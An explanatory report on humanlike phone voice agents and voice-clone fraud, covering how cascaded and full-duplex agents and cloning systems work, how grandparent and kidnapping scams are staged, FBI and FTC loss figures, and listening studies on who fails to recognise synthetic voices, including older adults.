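# Protecting vulnerable people from humanlike voice agents and voice-clone fraud on the phone

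## What are humanlike voice agents and cloned voices?

A voice agent is software that holds a live spoken conversation with no human operator. Companies and public agencies use voice agents to book appointments, answer customers and run surveys. An agent that an organisation runs openly for such tasks is a service bot. A synthetic voice is any machine-generated voice, and a voice clone is a synthetic voice that copies a specific real person's.

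Voice agents and voice clones are separate technologies. A service bot typically speaks in a stock voice, and a criminal can play a recording of a cloned voice over the phone without any conversational software. The two can also be combined, and the calls that worry people most are those in which software, or a stranger speaking through it, sounds exactly like the listener's daughter or bank manager.

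### One turn of a phone call

Most voice agents on the phone have been cascades, chains of separate programs that each do one job. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch*, a tutorial from the software company Salesforce, assembled a cascade for a hospital reception desk and timed its parts. One turn runs roughly like this:

1. The caller's speech arrives in slices of 20 milliseconds. A speech recogniser turns it into text as it comes, revising its guess until it settles on a final transcript, which takes a third to half a second.
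2. A small program called a voice activity detector watches for silence. After 700 milliseconds without speech, it marks the caller's turn as over.
3. The transcript goes to a large language model, the kind of text-predicting program behind chatbots, together with the conversation so far and a list of tools (checking a doctor's diary, say, or booking a slot). If the model asks for a tool, the software runs it and feeds the result back before the model writes its reply.
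4. A buffer collects the reply until it holds a whole sentence and passes that to a speech synthesiser. Sound starts to come out about 220 milliseconds later, while the language model is still writing the next sentence.

The overlap in the last step makes the conversation bearable. Qiu and colleagues put the wait at 1.6 seconds if each stage finishes before the next begins and 0.9 seconds if the stages overlap, and they measured 755 milliseconds in a working pipeline. The measured figure understates the full wait because it includes only the language model's first word (296 milliseconds), the first full sentence (143) and the synthesis (316), leaving out the recogniser and the 700 milliseconds of silence.

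Measured at the caller's ear, the wait is longer. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, set three agents to haggle over freight rates and played each of them the same recorded lines in telephone format. The median wait for an answer ran from 2.4 to 3.1 seconds, and every call to a tool added about a second. Between people, the commonest gap is under 0.2 seconds. (The audio never crossed a real phone network, which would have added delay of its own.)

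Newer systems merge the steps. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three generations of the company's voice products. The first chained three models. The second used a single model to take in and produce sound, but it still waited for silence before replying, so it could treat a short pause or background noise as the end of a turn. GPT-Live, released in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning it processes incoming sound while it speaks, and it chooses many times a second whether to talk, wait, stop or call a tool. It hands harder questions to a separate text model and can keep talking in the meantime. In September, OpenAI opened the model to outside developers, including for phone calls, at five cents a minute for the voice layer (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026).

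The practical difference shows when the caller talks over the agent. When a cascade's detector picks up speech, the software cuts the agent off and treats the new sound as the caller's next turn. This suits real interruptions but works badly when people say "uh-huh" or "ok" to signal that they are still there. Popoca Moran and colleagues tested GPT-Live and two cascades, which they built with the toolkits Pipecat and LiveKit and left on default settings.

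| | Pipecat (cascade) | LiveKit (cascade) | GPT-Live (single model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for an answer | 2.6 s | 3.1 s | 2.4 s |
| Word error rate | 6.0% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| Error rate on sums of money | 13.0% | 12.6% | 2.9% |
| Fell silent after an "uh-huh" | 26 of 28 | 21 of 22 | 20 of 29 |
| Fell silent with nobody speaking | 0 of 28 | 0 of 22 | 13 of 29 |
| Calls with a deal logged on an "ok" spoken over the agent | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

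The last row is based on only a few calls, but one Pipecat call shows the mechanism clearly. The caller had asked for 18,000 pesos. The agent began to raise its offer "to sixteen...", the caller said "ok" over it, and the agent logged a deal at 16,500. The conversation log contained the agent's whole intended message, including a closing question about whether the two sides agreed, although the caller had heard only the opening words. The language model was working from that log, so it treated the "ok" as a yes to the question.

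GPT-Live had a different fault. It talks while a tool is still running, so it can promise things the tool has not approved. In 61 of its 77 main calls, it offered at least one extra that the system never recorded. The cascades did so in 16 and 20 calls.

All the recorded lines came from one fluent speaker with a headset. Someone who pauses for a second to find a word, or who murmurs "yes, yes" out of politeness, would trigger the silence rule and the "ok" problem much more often. Full-duplex models should help with the pauses. OpenAI reports that Speak, a language-teaching company, cut interruptions of its learners by almost 80 percent after switching to one, but this is an early customer result from a product announcement.

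### How software copies a voice

To clone a voice, a speech synthesiser needs a numerical description of it as well as the text to be spoken. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small current system from the company Zyphra clones voices. A separate program, the speaker encoder, turns a clip of someone talking into a list of 192 numbers. Its developers trained it to tell speakers apart, so two clips of the same person should give similar lists whatever the person is saying. The synthesiser uses this list and the text to predict ten short codes for each fifteenth of a second of speech, and a decoder turns the codes into sound. With a different list, the same sentence comes out in a different voice. Engineers call the method zero-shot because it needs no retraining for a new target.

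A more direct method is to give the synthesiser the recording itself and have it continue in the same manner. This carries over the speaker's rhythm, but also the noise of the room. In Clark and colleagues' tests, this method matched the speaker less well than the list of numbers did, scoring 69.8 against 81.2 on a 100-point similarity scale. Genuine second recordings of the same people scored 73.8. The higher score for the list of numbers does not show that clones resemble a person more closely than the person's own recordings do, because the last stage of training rewarded the system for this score, which was 79.8 before. Still, by this automatic measure the clones fall within the range of genuine recordings. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) notes that human listeners also attribute synthetic speech to the person it imitates.

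The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes cloning a voice from three seconds of speech, which is shorter than most voicemail greetings. The team released its models for anyone to download, as Zyphra did with ZONOS3-Mini. The Zyphra model is small enough to produce speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone, with the first sound in under 0.8 seconds. Companies can build safeguards into their own services, as OpenAI does by limiting GPT-Live in ChatGPT to predefined voices and blocking imitation of real people, but someone who runs a downloaded model at home does not go through any company's checks.

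All of this is text-to-speech, which turns written text into a voice. Voice conversion starts with a person speaking instead. *X-VC* (Chen, 2026) describes how the software keeps the words but changes the voice, even to one that was not in its training data. *VOSSA* (2026) reports delays as low as 80 milliseconds in recent real-time systems, which is too short to notice on a phone call.

A fraudster who connects text-to-speech to a language model needs no human on the line, so one operator can run many calls at once. If a person types the lines instead, the conversation is slow and stilted. Voice conversion requires one person per call, but that person can improvise, cry, hurry the victim and answer unexpected questions in the cloned voice.

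### What the phone line takes away

A phone call carries only part of a voice. The UN telecommunications agency's standard for digital telephone speech, *Pulse code modulation (PCM) of voice frequencies* (ITU, 1988), is still in force and samples the sound 8,000 times a second. That rate cannot represent any frequency above 4,000 hertz, and in practice a traditional call passes about 300 to 3,400 hertz. The human voice runs from around 100 hertz to well over 10,000. The format stores each sample in eight bits, with finer steps for quiet sounds than for loud ones. Many mobile and internet calls now carry frequencies up to about 7,000 hertz, when the phones and networks at both ends support it.

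Much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies above the frequency limit of traditional phone calls, which is why people spell out their surnames on the phone. That limit also removes some of the faint flaws that might reveal synthetic speech to a listener or a program. In *SONAR* (2025), a detector's error rate rose from about 6 percent towards 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing, as the researchers removed the upper frequencies, though retraining on narrow-band sound restored most of its accuracy. A clone that would sound slightly off through good headphones can pass on a landline. People who already struggle to follow speech on the phone have even fewer cues to help them notice a fake.

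The number on the screen is not reliable evidence of who is calling either. Caller ID is data sent with the call, and the caller's equipment can set it to anything. Falsifying it is called spoofing. GAO's *Fake Caller ID Schemes* (2019), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how this became easy. In the 1980s and for some time afterwards, people could generally trust the display, and the routing equipment needed to falsify it was expensive. Once calls moved onto the internet, callers anywhere in the world could use free software on an ordinary computer to display a chosen number or a constantly changing series of numbers.

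Spoofing has honest uses. For example, a doctor calling a patient from a personal mobile may want the surgery's number to appear. But Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, warns that the display can also mimic a real company or person with no connection to the call. Ofcom revised its guidance to phone companies in July 2026, in *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026), to stop callers overseas from showing UK mobile numbers. The FCC, its US counterpart, tells people to hang up and call back on a number from a bill or statement. Phone companies have also begun to attach digital signatures that verify a number, although a caller with a valid signature may still be dishonest.

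### Two different problems

The same technology produces two kinds of trouble on the phone, and they call for different remedies.

One risk comes from legitimate organisations, whose bots may not say that they are bots, or may say so and then fail to cope with the person on the line. In *AI Telephone Surveying*, Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025) had a bot ring 104 American adults who had earlier agreed to take phone surveys. The bot said at the start that it was an AI. Of the 70 people who picked up, 29 hung up during the introduction and 30 finished. In a trial some weeks before, the bot had misheard uncommon words, and some calls had stalled in silence because the person and the software were each waiting for the other to speak. Nobody was harmed, since it was only a survey, but hanging up would have had consequences for those people if the call had been about a benefit claim or a hospital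 appointment.

The other problem is criminal impersonation, where the caller intends to steal money or information. A smooth, patient, fluent voice makes this worse. A duty to disclose that the caller is a machine binds organisations that have an address and a reputation, but fraudsters will ignore it.

Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disclosure by Design*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, that a phone call has no screen for a label, so people have only the voice to judge by, whether the caller is honest or not. They argue that if hard-to-detect machines become common, people may fall back on constant suspicion. That would hinder a hospital's voice agent as well as a criminal's.

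### What makes someone vulnerable on the phone

Vulnerability is easiest to study in four parts.

- Exposure is how many such calls reach a person and get an answer. Someone who picks up every call, or who has no other way to deal with the bank, is more exposed.
- Recognition is telling whether a voice is human or synthetic, or whether it belongs to the person it claims to be.
- Resistance is refusing a harmful request, whether or not one has seen through the voice.
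- The size of the harm is what a bad call costs this particular person. The same sum may be an annoyance to one household and the rent to another.

For fraud, the parts fit together in a rough formula. Let $N$ be the number of fraudulent calls a person answers, $q$ the chance that the voice takes them in, $a$ the chance that they comply when it does, $b$ the chance that they comply even when it does not, and $L$ the loss if they comply. The expected loss is then

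$$N \times [\,q a + (1-q)\, b\,] \times L.$$

Better recognition lowers $q$, but how much this saves depends on the gap between $a$ and $b$. The gap is wide if people pay mostly because they believe the voice, and teaching them to spot fakes then helps a great deal. If they pay because they are frightened, rushed or lonely, and would have paid a caller they half doubted, the gap is narrow and other measures, such as delaying the payment, are a better use of effort. The formula is crude, since one payment may well bring more calls and $N$ is therefore not really fixed, but it separates being fooled from being harmed, which people tend to confuse.

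All four parts can vary with a person's circumstances. Age, deafness, dementia or speaking a second language can also affect one or more of them, though how much is a question for evidence. In the survey by Leybzon and colleagues, one person asked the bot to wait while they looked for a quieter place. A parent whose son is travelling abroad is a much better target for a call in his voice while he is away, and a customer expecting the bank to ring at three is more likely to believe a caller who claims to be the bank at that time. A man with early dementia may be safer with his wife in the room than his healthy neighbour is when she is driving alone and a stranger calls to say that her account is being emptied.

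## How does a fraud call with a cloned voice work, and how much harm is recorded?

The family-emergency call, often called the grandparent scam, is older than voice cloning and doesn't require it. A caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, and an accomplice then asks for money. Cloning replaces only the caller's attempt to imitate a voice the victim has known for decades.

The fullest descriptions of how these calls work come from two American prosecutions, and neither mentions AI. *Thirteen Individuals Charged for Operating Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, August 2025) describes a call centre in the Dominican Republic whose workers allegedly took more than $5 million from over 400 people with an average age of 84. *Seven additional Canadian nationals charged* (IRS, 2026) summarises a second indictment, concerning call centres around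 Montreal that allegedly defrauded older people in more than 40 states between 2021 and 2024. Both accounts are allegations, but they agree on the main stages.

### The call, stage by stage

Fraudsters first need names and a plausible story. WBHM's *Dozens of Canadians are charged for scamming American grandparents* cites an FCC warning that they comb social media or buy stolen data. CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, said some also look up where family members live. To clone a relative's voice, fraudsters also need a few seconds of that person's speech, which they can often get from a holiday video posted online.

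In the Massachusetts case, an employee known as the "opener" followed a script and posed as a grandchild who had been in an accident. A cloned voice would fit at this stage, because the gang could prepare a short clip before dialling and avoid the delays of live synthesis. Sobbing would also help, because it covers flaws in the sound and gives the listener a reason why the voice seems a little off.

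The fake relative soon leaves the line. A "closer" then calls back as the grandchild's lawyer and asks for money for legal fees, or in the Montreal version for bail. The hand-over helps the gang because a fake grandson may be asked about family details that nobody expects a lawyer to know. The quality of the clone also stops mattering, since the victim is now talking to a human impostor whose voice they have never heard before.

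The lawyer also demands secrecy. The Montreal callers often told victims that a court had imposed a "gag order" on the case. This keeps the victim from calling the grandchild or the grandchild's parents, which would quickly end the fraud.

Victims pay quickly, by a method that is hard to reverse. The FTC lists wire transfers, cryptocurrency, payment apps and gift cards, with the caller asking for the numbers on the back of the cards. The two gangs mostly wanted cash. The Montreal group sent someone posing as a bail bondsman to the victim's door. The Dominican group sent rideshare drivers who did not know what was in the package, and sometimes had them take the victim to the bank for more cash.

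The gang may then call again. According to the Massachusetts charges, callers asked for money two or three more times, giving reasons such as a "mix up" or the death of a pregnant woman's baby in the crash. Employees allegedly kept a scoreboard of the openers and closers who had brought in money.

### Who says that the voice was a clone?

Sharon Brightwell, an 82-year-old in Florida, took a call from a woman who sounded like her daughter. The woman was crying and said she had been in a car accident and was in legal trouble. Brightwell gave more than $15,000 in cash to a courier who came to her home, and she discovered the fraud only when she spoke to her daughter. The Senate Aging Committee's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026) describes the case and states as fact that the caller used an AI clone of the daughter's voice, but it offers no recording or forensic test as evidence.

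Deborah Del Mastro's case is recorded in more detail, but the proof of cloning is no firmer. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports that a man rang Del Mastro in Martinez, California, one morning in May 2026 and said a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. She then heard what she took to be her daughter, panicking and apologising, until the sound cut off. The man ordered her not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her, and kept her on the phone for five hours while she wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. Her daughter was at work the whole time. The evidence for cloning is that Del Mastro recognised the voice, and the police were still investigating in October.

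The stages are the same as in the grandparent calls, but a kidnapper takes the place of the lawyer. The victim hears the relative's voice for a few seconds of the five hours.

A victim's certainty about hearing a relative doesn't establish that the voice was cloned, because a good sobbing impostor would leave much the same memory. The Dominican call centre allegedly convinced hundreds of people with employees reading from a script, so a frightened parent or grandparent can evidently mistake a stranger's voice for a relative's. Even so, Del Mastro and Brightwell may well have heard clones.

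In October 2026, police in Florida said that fraudsters had cloned the voice of the Osceola County sheriff and left a resident a voicemail about a fake arrest warrant (Cole, 2026, *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice*). The voicemail gives police a recording to compare with the sheriff's real voice. Cole also found reports of similar warrant and jury-duty calls in Georgia and Pennsylvania. Those reports do not explicitly mention cloning, although they note that some of the callers sounded like local officers.

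A case can also be labelled as voice cloning after the event. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, files USA Today's *Scammers accused of preying upon worried grandparents. What happened?* (2025) under a heading that says the Montreal ring allegedly used AI voice cloning. The prosecutors' release of May 2026 describes people making phone calls and does not mention AI. Counts of voice-clone fraud based on such a catalogue will include this case.

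### What the FBI counted in 2025

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes complaints about online crime, including many frauds that reach people by phone. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the centre received 1,008,597 complaints that year, with losses of $20.9 billion. For the first time, it also marked the complaints that mention AI. There were 22,364 of these, about 2 percent of all complaints, and their losses came to just over $893 million, about 4 percent of all losses.

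People aged 60 and over made 3,143 of the AI complaints and lost about $352 million. They therefore account for 14 percent of the complaints and 39 percent of the losses. The average loss works out as follows:

$$\text{aged 60 and over: } \frac{\$352.5\text{ million}}{3{,}143} \approx \$112{,}000$$

$$\text{everyone else: } \frac{\$893.3\text{ million} - \$352.5\text{ million}}{22{,}364 - 3{,}143} \approx \$28{,}000$$

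"Everyone else" includes people who did not give an age, since the form does not require one. Some of them must be over 60, so 14 percent is a minimum. About 22 percent of all complaints to the centre do not include an age. If that share is similar for the AI complaints, older people made about 18 percent of the AI complaints that include an age.

The fourfold gap in average loss may not be due to cloned voices, because most of the AI losses come from investment fraud. It accounts for $632 million, or 71 percent, from 4,356 complaints that average $145,000 each. These schemes use AI to generate thousands of chat conversations and to fake celebrity endorsements. The remaining AI complaints average about $14,500. The FBI does not split older people's AI losses by type of crime, but a few large investment losses would be enough to produce an average like $112,000.

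The FBI puts losses to family-emergency scams, which it calls "distress" scams, at just over $5 million for the year. Its wording leaves unclear whether that covers only the calls in which the victim suspected AI, but either way it is well under 1 percent of the AI figure. Complaints about people impersonating government officials account for $798 million in losses, of which $7 million comes from complaints that mention AI. A single corporate fraud can be far larger than the $5 million or $7 million recorded in these categories. Cole reports that in February 2026 a private bank transferred $108 million after fraudsters cloned the voice of a law firm's managing partner.

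### Complaints rose by 37 percent and losses by 59 percent

Reports of the FBI's figures differ on how fast older people's losses are growing. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* puts losses for people over 60 at about $7.7 billion, "up 37%" from 2024. The Senate Aging Committee reports the same total but a rise of nearly 60 percent.

According to the FBI's report, complaints from people aged 60 and over rose by 37 percent, to 201,266, and their losses rose by 59 percent, to $7.748 billion. The Senate committee's figure is therefore correct, and HSToday mistakenly applied the growth in complaints to the losses. Older people also accounted for 37 percent of all reported losses, which makes the two figures easy to confuse. CyberScoop uses 37 percent in that sense.

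These totals cover every kind of internet crime, so the rise is very weak evidence about cloned voices. For AI complaints, there are no figures from earlier years to compare with.

### Do older people lose more often, or just more?

The FBI publishes complaints and losses by age. Dividing losses by complaints gives an average loss that rises steeply with age. The last row below is the total minus the age groups.

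| Age | Complaints, 2025 | Reported losses | Average loss (nearest $500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,000 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,500 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,500 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |
| No age given | about 219,000 | about $4.1 billion | $19,000 |

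The average loss rises with every decade of age, as one would expect if older people simply have more savings to lose. But Americans over 60 filed fewer complaints per head than those in their forties. There are roughly twice as many of them, and they filed only a fifth more complaints. Similarly, a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad cites, estimated that 15 million American adults lost money to scams in 2025 and found no difference between age groups in how often this happened.

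Losses varied widely among the older people who complained to the FBI. About 6 percent of them (12,444 people) lost more than $100,000, while a typical older victim lost far less than the $38,500 average. Losses in the Massachusetts case were about $12,500 per victim, which gives a rough idea of how much people lose to a family-emergency call.

The FTC runs a separate system that covers consumer fraud of all kinds, online or not. It recorded $15.9 billion in losses for 2025 from about 3 million reports, up from $12.5 billion the year before, according to AARP's *New FBI Report*. People aged 50 and over reported losing $4.3 billion, and younger adults $2.3 billion. The remaining losses, more than $9 billion, are not assigned to either group, presumably because many people did not give their age, and they are large enough to change the comparison between young and old. Losses reported to the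 FTC by people aged 60 and over rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $2.4 billion in 2024. The FTC and FBI data overlap, so adding them together would count some losses twice.

Outside the United States, police figures for individual cases give some sense of scale. Greek police said in September 2026 that they had broken up a gang that cloned the voices of victims' relatives. Τσαϊλάρη (2026), in *Νέα επικίνδυνη απάτη*, reports two arrests, four more suspects and gains of over €1 million. That sum covers everything the gang is accused of, including thefts, and its members also posed as employees of service companies. In Hong Kong, police put the loss from a single deepfake video call in 2024 at HK$200 million (about $25.6 million). The victim, a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup, at first suspected fraud but relaxed because the other people on the call looked and sounded like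 colleagues.

### What the figures cannot show

The FBI marks a complaint as AI-related if it mentions artificial intelligence at all. The category therefore includes victims who think a chatbot wrote the emails they received, victims who heard a clone of their daughter's voice, and teenagers threatened with faked pictures. It has no subdivision for voice, and its breakdown by crime type covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints.

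The mark also depends on what the victim noticed and chose to write down. PPC Land, a trade publication, concludes that the true scale is almost certainly larger. This seems right for AI in general, because the FBI observes that many victims of investment fraud do not realise that AI was involved. In the Gallup survey, 12 percent of scams involved AI or a deepfake, more than five times the share in the FBI's complaints, though the survey also relies on victims' impressions. Cloned voices on the phone could be either undercounted or overcounted. Some people never suspect a clone because they still believe they spoke to a bank clerk, and others are so frightened by a human impostor that they report a clone.

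Many frauds are never reported to the FBI. USA Today reports that the Montreal ring took more than $21 million, or around $7 million a year, which is more than the FBI recorded for distress scams nationwide in 2025. The figures cover different years, and part of the gap may be a real decline, but a grandmother who hands cash to a man at her door has little reason to think of it as internet crime.

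Estimates of total losses, including unreported ones, vary widely. The FTC calculated that older adults may have lost as much as $81.5 billion in 2024, about 34 times the $2.4 billion they reported. That exceeds Gallup's estimate of $68 billion for adults of all ages in 2025. In *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, the Consumer Federation of America put the true cost of online crime in 2025 at $148 billion, about 7.1 times the FBI's total. Its $6.3 billion figure for AI fraud does not appear to be independent evidence, because it is almost exactly the FBI's $893 million multiplied by the same factor. Its cryptocurrency figure matches the FBI's in the same way. The calculation assumes that victims underreport AI fraud at the same rate as other online crime, which can't be tested with the FBI data.

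The Senate Aging Committee attributes much of the underreporting to embarrassment, confusion and the belief that nothing can be done. Some victims may also be unaware of the fraud. A person with dementia who has paid a "grandson" twice may not remember the calls, and someone who lives alone may have nobody who would notice the missing money. If so, the official figures are least complete for the most vulnerable people.

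## Who is least able to recognise a synthetic voice?

Fraud complaints depend on what victims noticed, so they cannot show how often someone took a synthetic voice for a real one. Researchers measure this in listening experiments, where they play people short clips and ask whether a voice is human or synthetic, or whether two clips come from the same person. In some ways this is easier than a real call, because most participants know that some clips may be fake and they lose nothing by being wrong. But they hear only a few seconds of speech and cannot ask the speaker a question.

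### Listeners in general

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 American speakers from two recordings each. They used a service from ElevenLabs, whose software was also used for a fake robocall imitating President Biden in 2024. They then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, who judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told the listeners that some voices were synthetic. When both clips were genuine and came from one speaker, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was genuine and the other was a clone of that speaker, listeners still answered "same" about 80 percent of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the median listener answered "same" only 11 percent of the time, so listeners were not simply agreeing to everything.

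Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether the voice was real or AI-generated. They were right about 67.4 percent of the genuine clips and 60.8 percent of the clones. Each of these figures depends partly on how suspicious the listeners were. Someone who calls every voice fake will catch every clone and misjudge every real person. Psychologists therefore combine the two into a single measure of sensitivity, written d′, which compares how often people say "AI" to a clone (60.8 percent) with how often they say it to a real person (100 − 67.4 = 32.6 percent):

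$$d' = z(0.608) - z(0.326) \approx 0.274 - (-0.451) \approx 0.73$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of zero means the listener cannot tell the two kinds of voice apart. A listener with no bias toward either answer is right 64 percent of the time at a d′ of 0.73, and would be right 84 percent at a d′ of 2.

Most callers on a real phone line are human, so a d′ of 0.73 is almost useless for screening calls. Suppose 10 callers in every 1,000 use a synthetic voice. A listener who performed as these participants did would rightly suspect 6 of the 10 and wrongly suspect 323 of the 990 human callers. A less suspicious listener would wrongly suspect fewer human callers but miss more of the synthetic voices.

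Barrington and colleagues found that people were more accurate on longer clips and on unscripted speech. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57 percent for sentences read aloud, 77 percent for spontaneous answers and 83 percent for clips that combined the two, though the differences were not statistically reliable. The researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. They advise against listening for background noise, because participants mentioned it as a clue 79 times but it did not help them.

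Earlier experiments gave somewhat higher scores, probably because the fakes were worse. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, tested 529 people in English and Mandarin, who were right about 73 percent of the time and gained little from practice. Their clips used only one speaker in each language. Warren, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb*, tested 1,212 people and also found 73 percent accuracy, with no improvement over the twenty clips each person heard. Accuracy ranged from 65 percent on the hardest of their three collections of fakes to 81 percent on the easiest. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* cites a pooled estimate of 62 percent for audio, but that estimate is based on only eight results.

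People do worse still when an experiment resembles ordinary life. *As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,276 people with a survey that looked like a social media feed. Participants were right about 53.7 percent of the audio clips. Across all media, including pictures and video, they recognised 64.6 percent of the genuine items but only 38.8 percent of those with synthetic content, so they tended to believe what they saw and heard.

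People may now be less likely to assume that a voice is real. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) compares an online game in which 1,768 players judged clips from 138 speech systems with a similar game from 2021. Players caught nearly as many fakes as before (71.2 percent, against 72.9), but their accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7 to 64.1 percent. The researchers conclude that people hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as they used to but have become more suspicious of all voices.

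Their figures suggest that people have also become worse at telling fake voices from real ones. Calculated as above, d′ fell from 1.21 to 0.92. If players had only become more suspicious, they would have caught about 80 percent of the fakes, because more suspicious players label more clips as fake, including real ones. Some of the genuine clips came from newer collections, which may account for part of the change. Commercial products, the systems criminals can most easily get, were among the hardest to detect. Players caught 61.3 percent of clips from these products, compared with about 75 percent from older designs.

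Practice helped a little in this game, which gave the right answer after every clip. Accuracy was 67 percent in a player's first five rounds and 71 percent among players who had played more than fifteen. Most players had stopped by round 50, and those who kept going may have been better to begin with.

*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) notes that listeners in some of developers' own tests now rate synthetic speech as more natural than recorded human speech. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in voices and did not find it, though researchers had already reported it for AI-generated faces.

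### Scam scripts

Most of these clips were neutral sentences, but *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the openings of fraud calls: a bank warning, a tax threat, a lottery win and a prize that required a fee. Two American men and two stock voices from the company Play.ht read the same scripts, calmly and urgently, producing eight human clips and eight synthetic ones. Twenty-two people judged all sixteen.

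The paper reports an accuracy of 37.5 percent, well below the 50 percent that guessing would produce, but also a d′ of about zero, which means guessing. The two figures seem to conflict because listeners could answer "uncertain", and the researchers counted that as wrong.

The paper's clip-by-clip results allow a rough count of the "uncertain" answers. The most common answer was wrong for eleven of the sixteen clips. Of the 242 answers to those clips, 137 were that wrong answer, so the other 105 were either correct or "uncertain". Listeners gave 132 correct answers in total, 63 of them on the other five clips, so 69 of the 105 were correct and 36 were "uncertain". The other five clips add between 4 and 35 "uncertain" answers, for a total of 40 to 71 out of 352. Excluding these, listeners were right 42 to 47 percent of the time, which is slightly worse than guessing but closer to chance than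 the 37.5 percent for all answers.

Even the corrected figure is weak evidence about people in general, because the experiment had only two human speakers, both reading aloud from scripts with every "uh" and "um" already written in. Some people sound wooden when they read such scripts, and listeners took five of the eight human clips for AI more often than not. The result could have been quite different with two better actors. The nine participants who had taken some kind of cybersecurity training got 6.4 clips right on average, compared with 6.0 for the whole group, but nine people are too few to show whether training works.

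The listeners took hesitations, breathing and emotion as signs of a human, and smooth or flat delivery as signs of a machine. Warren and colleagues heard similar reasoning, and many of their participants thought that computers could not produce accents. One changed their mind partway through, after an Irish voice made them doubt this. These rules of thumb tend to help fraudsters, who can add an "um" to a script and use the regional accents that many speech services offer.

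### Age

Baycrest, a Toronto centre for research on ageing, said in a statement (2023) that in its first study of the question, people of around 60 found AI speech more natural than people of around 30 did and were worse at identifying it. Björn Herrmann, who led that study, then ran experiments to find out why and reported them in *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function* (2025).

Hearing loss seemed the obvious explanation. It usually begins with high sounds, above about 4,000 hertz, where synthetic speech has less detail than human speech, so older people might miss a clue that younger people can hear. In the first experiment, 58 younger adults (average age 31) and 60 older ones (average age 61) heard 80 sentences spoken by ten people and ten of Google's WaveNet voices. After each sentence, they typed what they had heard and then judged whether the speaker was a human or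 a computer. Herrmann analysed only the sentences that a participant had typed without a mistake, so a failure to follow the words could not explain the result.

About half of each group heard the sentences with frequencies above 4,000 hertz filtered out. Filtering had no measurable effect on d′ in either group, and the older listeners did worse with or without it. This suggests that the younger listeners' advantage did not come from hearing the high-frequency clue. The older listeners recognised human voices as human about as often as the younger ones did, but they more often mistook the WaveNet voices for human.

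The filter's cutoff is close to the upper frequency limit of a traditional phone call, so this is the closest the listening experiments come to testing a landline. The result suggests that losing the high frequencies matters less to human listeners than to detection software. Real calls also remove the lowest frequencies of the voice and compress the rest, and Herrmann did not test either effect.

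He then worried that typing the sentence first might have strained older people's memory. He reversed the order of the tasks in a follow-up with 26 younger and 27 older adults, and the gap remained.

The last experiment tested a different explanation, with 75 younger and 86 older adults. They judged whether voices were synthetic, and they also named the emotion in phrases such as "Say the word pass", which an actress spoke in seven emotional tones, including anger, fear and pleasant surprise. Older adults did worse on both tasks. The groups differed by one standard deviation in d′, a measure of how well listeners told synthetic voices from real ones, so the average younger listener did better than about 84 percent of the older ones.

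People who were good at naming emotions were also better at spotting synthetic voices. This held within each age group and after Herrmann controlled for hearing and experience with voice assistants. Emotion recognition explained only part of the age gap, and a correlation cannot show that difficulty hearing tone of voice makes synthetic voices harder to spot. The result fits the theory that listeners detect synthetic speech more by its melody and rhythm than by the sound of single words.

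These results have limits that matter for fraud:

- WaveNet is an older system, and its voices are easier to spot than current clones.
- Herrmann excluded people with hearing aids or a history of neurological disease, and people who could not type out clear sentences accurately. The older adults who remained had close to normal hearing on average, so the title's "Not Hearing Function" holds for mild loss at most.
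- The participants did paid tasks online. The oldest was 79, whereas the average victim in the Massachusetts grandparent case was 84.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether age matters. In Cooke and colleagues' survey, accuracy fell with age, most steeply for clips with sound, but age explained only about 4 percent of the variation between people. Barrington and colleagues found no effect of age among listeners from 18 to 77. Müller and Choong found no age trend in their 2026 game, although older players had done worse in the 2021 version.

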